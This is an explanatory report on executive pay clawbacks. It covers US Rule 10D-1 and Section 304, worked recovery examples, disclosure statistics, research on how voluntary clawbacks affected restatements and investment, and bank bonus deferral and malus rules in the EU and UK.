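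If good supervision makes fraud less common, the threat of losing a year's bonus gives chief executives a reason to supervise their staff well, much as a bonus that lapses after a disaster gives them a reason to take care. This is an argument for taking the bonus even from someone who did nothing wrong, though that can seem unfair. It is a weaker argument for the size of the penalty, because an innocent officer can lose as much as a guilty one, however little the fraud added to the bonus.

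### From SEC lawsuits to company policies

In 2010 Congress instead made companies recover executive pay themselves. Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the SEC to order the stock exchanges to list only companies that have a compliant clawback policy. A company that doesn't adopt one, or doesn't follow it, can lose its listing. Section 956 calls for a separate rule on pay at banks and other financial firms, but regulators have never finished it.

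In a report quoted in the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), a Senate committee argued that shareholders should not have to pay for expensive lawsuits to recover erroneously awarded pay. The committee also wanted recovery not to require proof of misconduct.

The SEC took 12 years to write Rule 10D-1. It proposed the rule in 2015, asked for further comments in 2021 and 2022, and adopted it in October 2022. The exchanges gave companies until 1 December 2023 to adopt clawback policies covering pay received on or after 2 October that year, according to Mondaq's *December 1 Deadline Nears for Adoption of Clawback Policies*.

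| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to repay | The chief executive and chief financial officer | All executive officers, including former ones |
| What triggers it | A restatement that results from misconduct | A restatement to correct a material error, whoever caused it |
| Period | 12 months after the company publishes the false accounts | Three fiscal years before the company had to restate |
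| What they owe | All incentive and share-based pay, plus profits from selling shares | The part of their pay that correct figures would not have earned |
| Who acts | The SEC | The company |

Rule 10D-1 covers the president, the chief financial officer, the main accounting officer, the heads of important divisions and anyone else who makes policy for the company. These are generally the same people who must report their trades in the company's shares under Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act, as Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Dodd-Frank Act Clawback Rules* (2022) notes. Someone who was an executive officer for only part of the performance period is still covered, but not for pay received before becoming one.

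The three years run back from the date the board concludes, or reasonably should have concluded, that the company has to restate its accounts. If a company that reports by calendar year reaches that point in March 2027, it has to examine pay for 2024, 2025 and 2026. An executive "receives" pay in the year the company meets the relevant target, even if the money arrives later. A bonus for 2023 paid in February 2024 would therefore not be covered. Without this definition, a company could move pay out of the three years by changing the payment date.

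Nearly every listed company has to comply, including small ones and those that have listed only bonds. The SEC pointed out that this section of the act, unlike others, contains no instruction from Congress to consider exemptions.

### How a small error becomes a restatement

Accountants distinguish two kinds of restatement. A "Big R" restatement corrects accounts that were materially wrong when the company published them. The company has to warn investors not to rely on the old figures, and it labels the new ones "As Restated". A "little r" restatement corrects past errors that were each too small to matter but have together become too large to fix in a single year.

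The SEC gives the example of a company that overstates an expense by $20 a year and notices in the fifth year, when the total has reached $100. None of the $20 errors is material. But if the company corrected the full $100 in year five, $80 of that year's profit would belong to the four earlier years, and that would be enough to mislead investors. The company therefore has to revise the accounts for years one to four.

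No executive would owe anything in this example. The company had overstated its expenses, so its reported profits were too low, and bonuses that depended on profit were too small. The company must still check whether any executive was overpaid, because Rule 10D-1 also covers "little r" restatements.

### Recovering part of a $1 million bonus

Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 1% of the year's earnings. The company reports earnings of $100 million, then discovers that it counted some sales twice and restates them to $60 million. It calculates the recovery as follows:

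1. At reported earnings, the bonus was 1% of $100 million, or $1 million.
2. At restated earnings, it would have been 1% of $60 million, or $600,000.
3. The chief executive owes the difference, which is $400,000.

The company has to calculate this figure before tax, so the chief executive must repay all $400,000. If they paid tax at 40%, they kept only $240,000 of it, and the other $160,000 has to come from their own money unless they can get the tax back. An honest chief executive may therefore end up worse off than if the accounts had been right from the start. Under Section 304, the full $1 million would be at stake, but only if misconduct had caused the error.

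The amount also depends heavily on the bonus formula. If the chief executive gets $1 million for reaching earnings of $70 million and nothing otherwise, the same error means the chief executive must repay the whole bonus. If the bonus reaches its maximum of $1 million at $50 million of earnings, the chief executive owes nothing, because the corrected earnings of $60 million would have produced the same bonus.

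The rule also covers pay that depends on the share price or on shareholder returns. The amount to recover is much less certain for this pay, because nobody knows what the share price would have been if investors had seen the correct accounts. The company has to make a reasonable estimate and keep a record of how it did so.

### Why shares that vest with time are untouched

Suppose instead that the board had granted the chief executive 100,000 shares that vest after three years, whatever the company earns. The overstated earnings lift the share price from $10 to $14, and the chief executive sells everything for $1.4 million. When the company corrects its accounts, the price falls back to $10. The chief executive has gained $400,000 from the error, as much as in the bonus example, but the company doesn't have to recover any of it.

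This is because Rule 10D-1 compares what executives received with what they would have received if the figures had been correct. Here both amounts are 100,000 shares. The result would change if the board had granted the shares because the previous year's earnings reached a target, since the grant would then depend on the accounts.

For the same reason, the rule doesn't cover salaries, nor does it cover bonuses that a board awards entirely at its discretion or for something like opening a certain number of shops. Section 304 can reach the gain on the shares if the chief executive sold them within 12 months of the false accounts and the error came from misconduct. Neither provision would reach the same gain if the head of a division had made it.

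### Exceptions and insurance

Unlike British remuneration committees, American boards have little choice about whether to recover the money. A company can give up a recovery only if its independent directors decide that it is impracticable on one of three grounds:

- It would have to pay outsiders, such as lawyers, more than the amount at stake. The company has to make a reasonable attempt at recovery before it can rely on this.
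- Recovery would violate a law of the company's home country that was already in place when the SEC published the rule in November 2022.
- Recovery would probably cost a pension plan for ordinary employees its tax advantages.

Boards have more freedom over how they recover pay. They can ask for cash, cancel shares or deduct the amount from other pay, as long as they act reasonably promptly.

The company can't compensate executives for what they lose to a clawback or pay for insurance against that loss. Executives may buy such insurance with their own money, though this would weaken the rule's effect on their behavior. A board could also quietly make up for a clawback with a larger award the next year, which is hard to prevent because the board can always find another reason for the increase.

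### What companies have recovered

The cover of the annual report has two boxes that companies must tick where they apply. One shows that the accounts correct an earlier error, and the other that the correction required the company to check whether executives had to return any pay. A company that had to check must also describe the outcome. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the newsletter Deep Quarry, has counted these disclosures. The table combines her figures from the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) with those in Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026) for the first half of 2026.

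| Number of companies that | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked the box for a corrected error | 289 | 235 | 142 |
| Ticked the box for a recovery analysis | 53 | 90 | 57 |
| Described a recovery analysis | 32 | 63 | 25 |
| Disclosed a clawback | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The 2024 figures for corrected errors are probably unusually high. In May of that year the SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers, so its clients had to find new auditors, who then discovered old mistakes.

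The gap between the first two rows is harder to explain. Ervine finds it surprising, since nearly all error corrections should require an analysis, and suggests that voluntary restatements may be more common than expected. Some companies may also be filling in the boxes wrongly, in which case companies could have disclosed fewer clawbacks than they should have made.

A separate survey by Mark Borges of the pay consultancy Compensia, reported in August in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026), found 118 companies with a completed analysis, of which 19 had to recover pay. They had recovered $9.8 million in total, with a median recovery of $193,000 and an average of $561,000. Recoveries ranged from $2,900 to $3.8 million, so a single company accounts for almost 40% of the total.

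Borges found 19 clawbacks and Usvyatsky found 14, although both found about the same number of recovery analyses. Some companies hadn't finished their analysis when they filed their annual reports, and recoveries they disclosed later may explain part of the difference. On either count, nobody owed anything in the great majority of analyses.

Two of the companies in Borges's survey waived repayment. One relied on the exception for impracticable recoveries, and the other could not contact its former executives. Being unable to find someone isn't one of the three permitted grounds for waiving repayment, although the cost of a search might qualify.

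### Why so few analyses end in recovery

At first, the rule's starting date excluded much of executives' pay. A company that restated in early 2024 had to look back over three years, but could ignore anything executives had received before 2 October 2023. This has become a weaker explanation for the small number of clawbacks over time. For a company with calendar-year accounts that restated in 2026, the three years were 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the rule covered all three annual bonuses because the 2023 bonus counts as received at the end of that December. Yet only four companies disclosed a clawback in the first half of 2026.

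The main reasons probably lie in how the recovery is calculated. An error leads to a recovery only if it made the results look better than they were, affected a measure that determined someone's pay, and changed the amount that the formula produced. Many errors don't meet all three conditions. For example, a company might have misclassified a loan on its balance sheet, which has no effect on a bonus based on sales. Or it might have overstated profit by 2% in a year when profit was too low to earn a bonus anyway. Little r restatements are especially unlikely to change anyone's pay by much, because the error in each past year is small by definition.

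Some companies also have no pay that the rule covers, because their executives receive only salaries, discretionary bonuses and shares that vest with time. The published counts don't show how often each of these reasons applied, so it is unclear whether companies are designing pay to avoid the rule or would have paid their executives this way regardless.

The rule may be working even though the sums recovered are small. If executives now check the accounts more carefully, there will be fewer errors and fewer recoveries. The SEC expected this effect, and studies of companies that adopted clawbacks earlier are a better test of it than the amount recovered.

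### Did the SEC go further than Congress allowed?

Section 954 requires recovery after "an accounting restatement due to the material noncompliance" of the company with a financial reporting requirement. Trotter (2025), in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?*, argues that a little r restatement doesn't meet this condition because the old errors were immaterial, so the published accounts were never materially wrong. The material error would have been in the current year's accounts, and the company prevents it by revising the earlier figures before it publishes those accounts. Trotter, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, concludes that the SEC is punishing a violation that never happens.

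The SEC answered this objection when it adopted the rule. It said that the error is material to the current year's accounts if the company leaves it alone or corrects it all at once, and that Congress did not limit the section to accounts that a company had already published. It also argued that accounting standards treat both kinds of correction as restatements. Trotter answers that those standards don't apply to immaterial items. And in 2015, a senior SEC official had said that the original proposal covered only Big R restatements.

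In 2021, fewer than a quarter of the 227 restatements that the SEC's economists counted were Big R. Trotter calculates from their figures that including little r restatements increased the number of possible triggers by more than 420%. The amount of money at stake must have increased by much less.

Another complaint is about who is covered. Congress wrote "executive officer", but the SEC used a broader definition that always includes the principal accounting officer, even one who isn't an executive officer under the usual definition. The SEC reasoned that Congress could have limited the section to the few executives whose pay companies disclose individually, and chose not to. That is a good reason to cover all executive officers, but it doesn't explain covering an accounting officer who isn't one.

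Trotter has the stronger argument on the wording, but the SEC has the stronger one on the purpose, which was to stop executives from keeping money they had not earned. If an error raises an executive's bonus by $50,000, the executive is overpaid by that amount whether or not the error mattered to investors. Limiting the rule to Big R restatements would also give executives a personal reason to insist that an error was immaterial, and they usually have some influence over that judgment.

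A statute's purpose may count for less in court than it once did. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must decide for themselves which reading of an unclear statute is best instead of deferring to the agency's. But even if a court accepted all of Trotter's argument, the statute would still require recovery of pay after a Big R restatement.

### The SEC's proposal of November 2026

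On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rewrite its rules on disclosing executive pay. At a discussion it had held the year before with companies, investors and advisers, several speakers complained that the clawback requirements were difficult to comply with, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). Others wrote in to defend the requirements. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Nears Proposal to Scale Back Executive Compensation Disclosures* quotes a form letter arguing that clawbacks make investors feel safer.

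The SEC's proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would change the rules on what companies disclose about clawbacks but leave the duty to recover pay in place. Rule 10D-1 is not on its list of rules and forms to be changed. Companies would still have to disclose what they had done to recover pay, under a new Item 402(g) that would replace the current Item 402(w).

*The SEC Just Put Executive Pay Disclosure on a Diet* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that the boxes on the cover of the annual report would disappear. Removing them would save companies very little work, but it would make it considerably harder for outsiders to count restatements and clawbacks as Usvyatsky does. They would have to search the text of each report to find the companies that had corrected an error.

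The proposal would also reduce the number of executives whose pay a company discloses individually, in most cases from five or more to two (SEC, 2026). A company currently has to name any of these executives who still owes money after 180 days or whose repayment it has waived. With a shorter list, investors might no longer learn which other senior executives had failed to repay.

This is only a proposal, and the SEC may change or abandon it. The public has 60 days to comment after its official publication. If the SEC adopts final rules in 2027, companies with calendar-year accounts could use them from 2028 and would have to from 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Until then, the existing disclosure requirements apply.

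## What clawback provisions changed in companies that adopted them

Many American companies adopted clawback policies long before Rule 10D-1 required them. About 1% of S&P 1500 companies had one in 2000, and more than 60% did by 2013, according to figures cited in *Where are the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, 2020). Most of these policies were narrower than the later rule because they let the board recover pay only after misconduct. Nearly all the evidence on whether clawbacks improve accounts comes from these companies. Since they chose to adopt the policies, they may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their accounts.

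### Comparing companies that volunteered with those that did not

*The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) compared 343 non-financial companies in the Russell 3000 that had adopted a clawback by 2009 with 1,840 that had not. The adopters were larger and more profitable, and they had more independent directors and smaller insider shareholdings. Such companies might keep better accounts even without a clawback. A board that already trusts its accounts also risks little by adopting a clawback, so it may adopt one just to show investors that the accounts are sound.

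The researchers therefore compared changes instead of levels. They measured how much less often adopters had to restate their profits after adoption, then subtracted the change at non-adopters over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. As a further check, they estimated each company's probability of adopting a clawback from its size, debt, profits, past restatements, board and owners, and paired each adopter with a non-adopter that had nearly the same probability. This method, called propensity-score matching, produced 254 pairs.

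Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. Suppose a strict new head of the audit committee introduces a clawback and also replaces a careless accounting team. The accounts could then improve even if the clawback had no effect. Chan and colleagues found that the boards, owners and choice of auditor changed no more at adopters than at other companies. That makes this explanation less likely, although no database records how strict a director is.

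### Fewer restatements and more trusted profits

Companies that adopted clawback provisions eventually restated 11.9% of their yearly profit figures from before adoption and 1.3% of those from after. About half of that fall probably had causes other than the provisions. In a matched comparison, the researchers gave each non-adopter an imaginary adoption year, and restatements became about 6 percentage points less likely after it. The fall at adopters was 6 points larger.

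The table shows the estimated changes at adopters relative to all non-adopters.

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Chance of later restating the year's profit | 8 percentage points lower |
| Chance that the auditor reports a material weakness in internal controls | 3.3 percentage points lower |
| Audit fees | 6.5% lower |
| Time from year-end to the audit report | 1.6 days shorter |
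| Share price reaction to an earnings surprise worth 0.1% of the share price | 0.08 percentage points larger |

Companies in the sample took about 15 months on average to discover an error, so they may not yet have found some errors in their latest accounts. The result still held without 2009, the last year. Before adoption, the adopters had also restated their accounts slightly more often than other companies, which counts against the idea that only companies with clean accounts adopt clawbacks.

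deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, also matched adopters with similar companies. They too found fewer misstatements after adoption and a stronger response from investors to reported earnings. Shareholders seem to welcome the policies as well, since Iskandar-Datta and Jia (2013), in *Valuation Consequences of Clawback Provisions*, found that share prices rose when companies adopted them.

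Audit fees may be lower because the accounts are safer, or because auditors check less carefully when a company has a clawback. In the second case, auditors may also find fewer errors, and restatements would then fall even if the accounts were no better. Diane Denis, who discussed the 2012 study at a conference, raised this objection in print. She also suggested that managers might be reluctant to disclose errors that would cost them money.

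### What executives ask for in return

A bonus is worth less to an executive if the company might take it back. Suppose an executive has a salary of $1 million and a bonus of $1 million. There is a 10% chance that the company will recover the whole bonus because of an error the executive could not have prevented. Suppose also that the executive's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of total pay, a common way to represent dislike of risk. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed total, *X*, that the executive would find equally attractive. In millions of dollars:

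ln *X* = 0.9 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 1

This makes *X* about 1.866, so the bonus is worth $866,000 to the executive, even though the company expects to pay $900,000 after recoveries. To match a safe bonus of $1 million, the company has to offer about $1.16 million. It will then pay $1.044 million on average, $44,000 more than the safe bonus.

An executive who can prevent errors by checking the accounts carefully faces less of this risk. Clawbacks that apply only to misconduct should therefore raise pay less than those that also cover honest mistakes.

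After companies adopt clawbacks, their total pay seems to rise relative to pay at similar companies, mostly in the parts that don't depend on results. The evidence is limited, and a board rewriting its contracts may also raise pay for other reasons. But a shift towards salary would make sense, because clawbacks rarely cover it. Boards have the same reason to favour shares that vest with time alone, though the new ISS policy on such shares will make it hard to tell how many boards choose them for this reason.

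Finance chiefs' bonuses appear to depend more on return on assets after a company adopts a clawback, and the increase is larger than for other senior executives, according to the American Accounting Association. The proposed explanation is that companies can safely reward finance chiefs more for raising profit if the chiefs would lose money by misreporting it.

### Cutting research instead of adjusting the accounts

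An executive who wants to report a higher profit can use more optimistic accounting estimates or spend less on research, advertising and staff. An auditor may challenge an estimate but has no reason to object to a cancelled research project. The cancellation can't lead to a restatement, so it can't trigger a clawback.

The four researchers behind the 2012 study tested whether clawbacks push executives towards such cuts. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption*, matched companies twice, leaving 236 pairs that were statistically indistinguishable on 12 measured characteristics. They found these changes at adopters relative to non-adopters:

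- Discretionary accruals that raise profit (unusually optimistic accounting estimates) fell by 2% of assets.
- Discretionary spending, which includes research, advertising and administration, fell by 2.4% of assets.
- Cash flow from operations fell by 1.4% of assets. This suggests that some companies brought sales forward by offering discounts or easy credit.

The researchers found no fall in the combined total of accounting and real adjustments. They estimate that it rose by 2.6% of assets, though the increase is significant only at the 10% level. About 58% of adopters moved from accounting adjustments to real ones, compared with 30% of the matched companies.

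The shift appeared mainly at companies with strong growth prospects and at those whose large shareholders trade often, where executives are under more pressure to meet short-term profit targets. Adopters that made more real adjustments had a return on assets 1.9 percentage points higher in the year of adoption, but the gain disappeared over the next two years. Their share returns were better at first and worse by the third year.

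Executives at companies that adopted clawbacks may have become more honest in their accounts but more short-sighted in their investments, like the managers in Stein's model. A clawback lengthens an executive's horizon only for harm that can lead to a restatement.

The evidence for this shift has weaknesses. The researchers treat spending as abnormally low when it is below what a statistical model predicts from the company's size and sales, so their measure also counts sensible savings. Cutting costs raises profits that year, and some of the later decline may just be a return to normal. However, adopters that didn't increase real adjustments showed no such rise and fall. The researchers also calculated that a hidden difference between the paired companies would have to raise the odds of adoption more than fourfold to explain the shift.

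### Less risk, which suits some companies better than others

Some later researchers interpret the fall in investment more favourably, as a sign that executives stopped investing too much. Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, found that after adoption, share returns become less volatile and companies invest and finance themselves more conservatively. They argue that this is because risky policies are associated with many of the events that trigger clawbacks, so an executive can make a clawback less likely by running a safer business. A company with unpredictable sales, for example, has to rely more on estimates, some of which will turn out to be badly wrong.

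Babenko and colleagues conclude that, on average, shareholders benefit from the lower risk. The gains are larger at companies that have a history of wrongdoing, do little research and have few opportunities to grow. Chan and colleagues also found the clearest shift to real cuts at growing companies. Clawbacks may therefore be less useful to a drug company than to a cement company.

Lenders seem to approve of clawbacks. Chan, Chen and Chen (2013) find in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on bank loan contracting* that banks charge adopters lower interest rates, even though they accept that clawbacks lead managers to cut research. The banks also include more loan conditions that depend on the accounts, presumably because they trust the accounts more. But this is weak evidence that clawbacks are good for shareholders, because a lender earns nothing extra when a research project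 succeeds.

### Reluctance to admit an error

Restatements might also fall because executives resist them after someone has found an error. Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, tested this in an experiment with 112 senior finance executives, who had an average of 20 years' experience. Posner describes how it worked:

1. Each participant played the finance chief of an invented company with a clawback policy. Total pay was $2.5 million.
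2. For half the participants, 40% of that pay depended on results. For the others it was 80%.
3. The company's auditor proposed a restatement because the company had valued its equipment too aggressively. Accepting the proposal would trigger a clawback of the incentive pay.
4. Half the participants had an auditor who knew the industry well. The others had an experienced auditor with little knowledge of it.
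5. The participants rated how likely they were to agree to the restatement.

When the auditor did not know the industry, participants with more incentive pay at stake were about 40% less likely to agree with the auditor than those with less. They most often objected that the auditor's method was subjective. The amount at stake made little difference when the auditor knew the industry.

Pyzoha attributes this reluctance to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. Finance executives may therefore fight harder to keep a bonus they have already received than they would have fought to earn it. In an earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Executive Compensation and Auditor Industry Specialization* (Pyzoha, 2013), the 60 participants said they would be very likely to ask for the auditor's national office to become involved but very unlikely to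 ask for the auditor's dismissal.

The experiment shows that having more money at stake makes executives more resistant to a restatement when they have room to argue. Every participant was subject to a clawback, so it can't show how executives would have behaved without one. The valuation was open to debate, so a participant who disagreed wasn't necessarily being dishonest, but debatable cases are also the ones in which a finance chief can delay or prevent a restatement. Experiments with auditors have not confirmed a related fear that clawbacks make auditors less willing to propose restatements.

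### Calling a serious error minor

A company can also correct an error through a "little r" revision, which doesn't admit that the error was serious. Under most voluntary policies, executives then kept their pay, because only a "Big R" restatement triggered a clawback. Big R restatements have fallen by more than 80% since 2005, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*.

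Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, checked little r revisions against the usual tests of whether an error is material. A common rule of thumb is that an error is material if it exceeds 5% of profit, but a smaller one can also be material, for example if it turned a loss into a profit or let the company meet analysts' forecasts. Thompson found that 29% of the revisions met at least one test and perhaps should have been Big R restatements. Companies were 15% to 29% more likely to report such revisions when a restatement could trigger a clawback. The effect was especially clear when the policy didn't require misconduct and when the correction greatly reduced past profit.

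The size of the effect is uncertain because the published estimates are much smaller than those in an earlier version, which Thompson summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019). In that version, 45% of revisions met a test for materiality, and companies with clawbacks reported 70.1% of their material errors as revisions, against 26.8% for companies without them. It also found that share prices fell more over the month after a suspect revision than after a minor one, though not in the first three days, so investors seem to notice these errors slowly.

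Meeting one test doesn't prove that an error was material, since 5% of a very small profit is trivial. Accounting Today's *Putting financial revisions and restatements in perspective* points out that the audit committee and the company's lawyers take part in the decision along with executives, and that the auditor sometimes finds the mistake. Their involvement makes it harder to mislabel an obvious error, but a determined executive may still prevail when the classification is debatable, as in Pyzoha's experiment.

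The SEC removed much of this incentive by including "little r" restatements in Rule 10D-1. An executive can still gain by arguing that an error is small enough to correct in the current year's accounts, because that requires no restatement and so triggers no recovery.

### Threats that companies rarely carried out

Christensen and colleagues examined 6,736 restatements from 2004 to 2019, of which 500 involved alleged misconduct. They could match only 15 to a clawback that the company itself had started. The SEC enforced another 24. Even after 2009, when the SEC began to use Section 304 more aggressively, companies recovered pay in only 7% of cases with alleged misconduct.

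Christensen and colleagues looked for "silent clawbacks", in which a board cuts an executive's later pay without saying why. They found no sign that these were common, because restatements with alleged misconduct didn't appear to affect the total pay of chief executives and finance chiefs. Companies that dismissed their chief executive or finance chief were less likely to claw back pay, so boards may see dismissal as punishment enough. The researchers suspect that many policies were mainly for show.

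Companies seldom enforce clawbacks, which makes the large fall in restatements after adoption harder to explain. Executives might have feared clawbacks before they knew how rare they would be, or feared for their reputations. If so, the effect could fade as they learn that enforcement is rare. But executives who don't expect a clawback also have little reason to hide errors or cut research to avoid one. Rare enforcement therefore makes those rival explanations less likely too, and makes it more likely that some unmeasured difference between adopters and other companies explains part of the results.

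### What the mandatory rule can add

Rule 10D-1 should eventually provide better evidence, because companies can no longer choose whether to have a clawback. No study of its effect on the quality of accounts or on investment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The rule took effect for almost every listed company at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. Researchers could compare companies that already had a strict policy with those that had none. They could also compare companies that pay profit-based bonuses with those that pay only salaries and time-based shares, but boards still choose how to pay executives. And if errors still take about 15 months to discover, many made in 2025 have not yet been found.

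*What Clawbacks Tell Investors About Pay Design* (2025) reports that Olga Usvyatsky expects "little r" restatements, which correct errors too small to matter to investors, to become the more common trigger for clawbacks. Such an error can still cost an executive a large bonus if profit only just reached the target. Executives whose bonuses depend on reaching a target therefore have more reason to argue about small errors than those whose bonuses rise gradually with profit.

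### The cost of admitting an error

Both mandatory and voluntary clawbacks usually depend on a correction, and the executives who would lose money often have a say in whether the company makes one. Suppose a finance chief privately discovers an honest mistake that raised their bonus by *R*. If they report it, they must repay *R*. If they stay quiet, someone else will find the error with probability *q*, and they will then owe *R* plus an extra penalty, *F*, for hiding it. Reporting the error is the cheaper choice only if:

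*F* > *R* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If *R* is $400,000, the extra penalty has to exceed $400,000 when the chance of discovery is 50%, and $1.6 million when the chance is 20%.

Rule 10D-1 requires the same repayment whether the executive reported the error or hid it. Executives can also benefit from delay because of the rule's three-year limit. At a company with calendar-year accounts, the finance chief can lose their 2024 bonus over an error in that year's figures if the need to restate arises in 2027, but not if it arises in 2028. Any extra penalty for hiding an error has to come from elsewhere, such as fraud law, dismissal or Section 304.

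A larger clawback gives executives more reason both to prevent errors and to hide the ones they fail to prevent. Companies can limit the hiding by letting people with nothing to repay decide whether to correct an error, such as independent directors advised by an auditor who knows the industry. In Pyzoha's experiment, having that kind of auditor was enough to remove the effect of bonus size. A company might also want to let executives who report an error promptly keep part of the excess pay, but Rule 10D-1 doesn't allow this.

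## Bank bonus deferral and malus rules since 2008

Clawback rules for ordinary companies are meant to make executives act in shareholders' interests. That isn't enough at a bank, because depositors and taxpayers may bear part of the loss if it fails, so shareholders may want it to take too much risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, European regulators made banks defer much of their senior staff's bonuses and keep the power to cancel them. Britain went furthest and made its most senior bankers wait seven years for their deferred bonuses, then cut the wait to four in October 2025. Congress ordered a similar American rule in 2010, but regulators have never finished it.

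### Why bank shareholders may want too much risk

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, funded by $95 million of deposits and $5 million of shareholders' money. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $14 million. The bet loses an average of $2 million, but shareholders gain an average of $2.5 million, because they gain $10 million if it succeeds and lose only their $5 million if it fails. Depositors, or whoever insures them, lose the other $9 million. Insured depositors have little reason to object, because they get their money back either way.

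Locking up the executive's shares for ten years doesn't solve this problem, because the bet raises the average value of the shares no matter when the executive sells them.

Regulators can respond by having banks pay part of the bonus in something that loses value when creditors are in danger, such as a bond that the bank can write down. They can also have banks cancel bonuses for reckless decisions, including those that turned out well. For example, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper on bankers' pay, says that a bank should consider cutting the pay of staff who break its risk limits, even if the bank then hedges the position and avoids a loss.

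### The international standards of 2009

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, issued general principles on bankers' pay in April 2009. According to its *Compensation Practices*, pay should take account of every type of risk and fall when risks turn out badly, just as it rises when they turn out well.

More specific standards followed in September. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) cover senior executives and other staff who can materially affect a bank's risk:

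- Banks should defer a substantial part of variable pay (bonuses and other pay that depends on results), such as 40% to 60%. For the most senior and highest-paid people, the share should be higher, for instance above 60%.
- Deferral should last at least three years, and the pay should vest no faster than evenly over the period.
- A substantial part of variable pay, such as more than half, should be in shares or something similar.
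- If the bank or the banker's line of business does badly before the pay vests, the bank should take back unvested pay.
- Staff should promise not to hedge their deferred pay.

The standards use "clawed back" to mean taking away unvested pay, which this report calls malus. They don't require misconduct for this, so a careful banker can lose unvested pay because of a colleague's losses.

### What the European Union requires

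The standards aren't law, and many of their numbers are only examples. The European Union made them binding and lengthened the minimum deferral period. Article 94 of *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), as later amended, requires banks to defer at least 40% of variable pay, or 60% if the amount is particularly high. The minimum deferral period is four to five years, or five for directors and senior managers of significant banks.

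At least half of variable pay must be in shares or similar instruments and, where possible, bonds that the bank can write down or convert into shares. Up to 100% of variable pay must be subject to malus or clawback. The bank must set its own criteria, which have to cover staff who were responsible for significant losses or fell short of standards of fitness and propriety. Most banks with assets of €5 billion or less are exempt from deferral. So are staff whose variable pay is no more than €50,000 and no more than a third of total pay.

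The directive also limits variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approve. This cap partly undermines malus, because a bank can't cancel fixed pay when someone's decisions turn out badly. If a bank wants to pay someone €3 million, at least €1 million of it must be fixed. Britain opposed the cap for this reason while it was an EU member and abolished its own version in 2023.

The EU may soon change its rules too. In July 2026 the European Commission published *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking*. The Commission will review pay rules, among other subjects, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission communication on competitiveness in single banking market* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector* expects legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2027.

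### Britain's seven years

Britain's first deferral rules set a minimum of three years. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought deferral should reflect how long problems in banking take to surface, and wanted regulators to require that a substantial part of pay be deferred for up to ten years. In June 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority settled on seven years for senior managers, who include chief executives and finance chiefs. None of their deferred pay could vest before the third year. The deferral period was five years for risk managers and three to five for other material risk takers.

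The regulator reasoned that five to seven years was close to the average length of a business cycle, so a loan made in a boom would probably go through a downturn before the senior manager responsible for it received the whole bonus.

Banks also had to be able to claw back pay for seven years after awarding it, and for up to ten if a senior manager was still under investigation. For senior managers, the normal clawback period ended just as the last deferred instalment vested, so clawback mattered mainly for money received earlier.

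### The cut to four years

By 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had concluded that seven years was too long. Banks told it they struggled to recruit senior people, including from technology companies, and most other countries had shorter periods. The PRA also cited research linking longer deferral to higher fixed pay, which malus can't reduce.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) first proposed a minimum deferral period of five years for senior managers and four for other material risk takers. Some banks asked for shorter periods, and in policy statement PS21/25 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority set a minimum of four years for both groups. They also stopped expecting banks to make staff hold deferred shares for up to a year after vesting. With that holding period included, the PRA's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the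 change as a cut from eight years to four. Senior managers' deferred pay can now start to vest after one year instead of three.

The regulators changed the deferred percentage as well. Under the old rules, crossing a threshold of £500,000 could raise the rate on the whole bonus from 40% to 60%. Increasing a bonus from £490,000 to £510,000 would then reduce the amount paid immediately from £294,000 to £204,000. Now banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above it. For a £1 million bonus:

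1. 40% of the first £660,000 is £264,000.
2. 60% of the remaining £340,000 is £204,000.
3. The bank must defer the sum of these, £468,000. At a flat 60% it would have had to defer £600,000.

The next table shows how much of that bonus a bank could still cancel at each point if it paid a senior manager as early as the rules allowed.

| Time since the award | Unvested under the old rules | Unvested under the new rules |
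|---|---|---|
| At the award | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| After 1 year | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| After 2 years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| After 3 years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| After 4 years | £360,000 | £0 |
| After 5 years | £240,000 | £0 |
| After 6 years | £120,000 | £0 |
| After 7 years | £0 | £0 |

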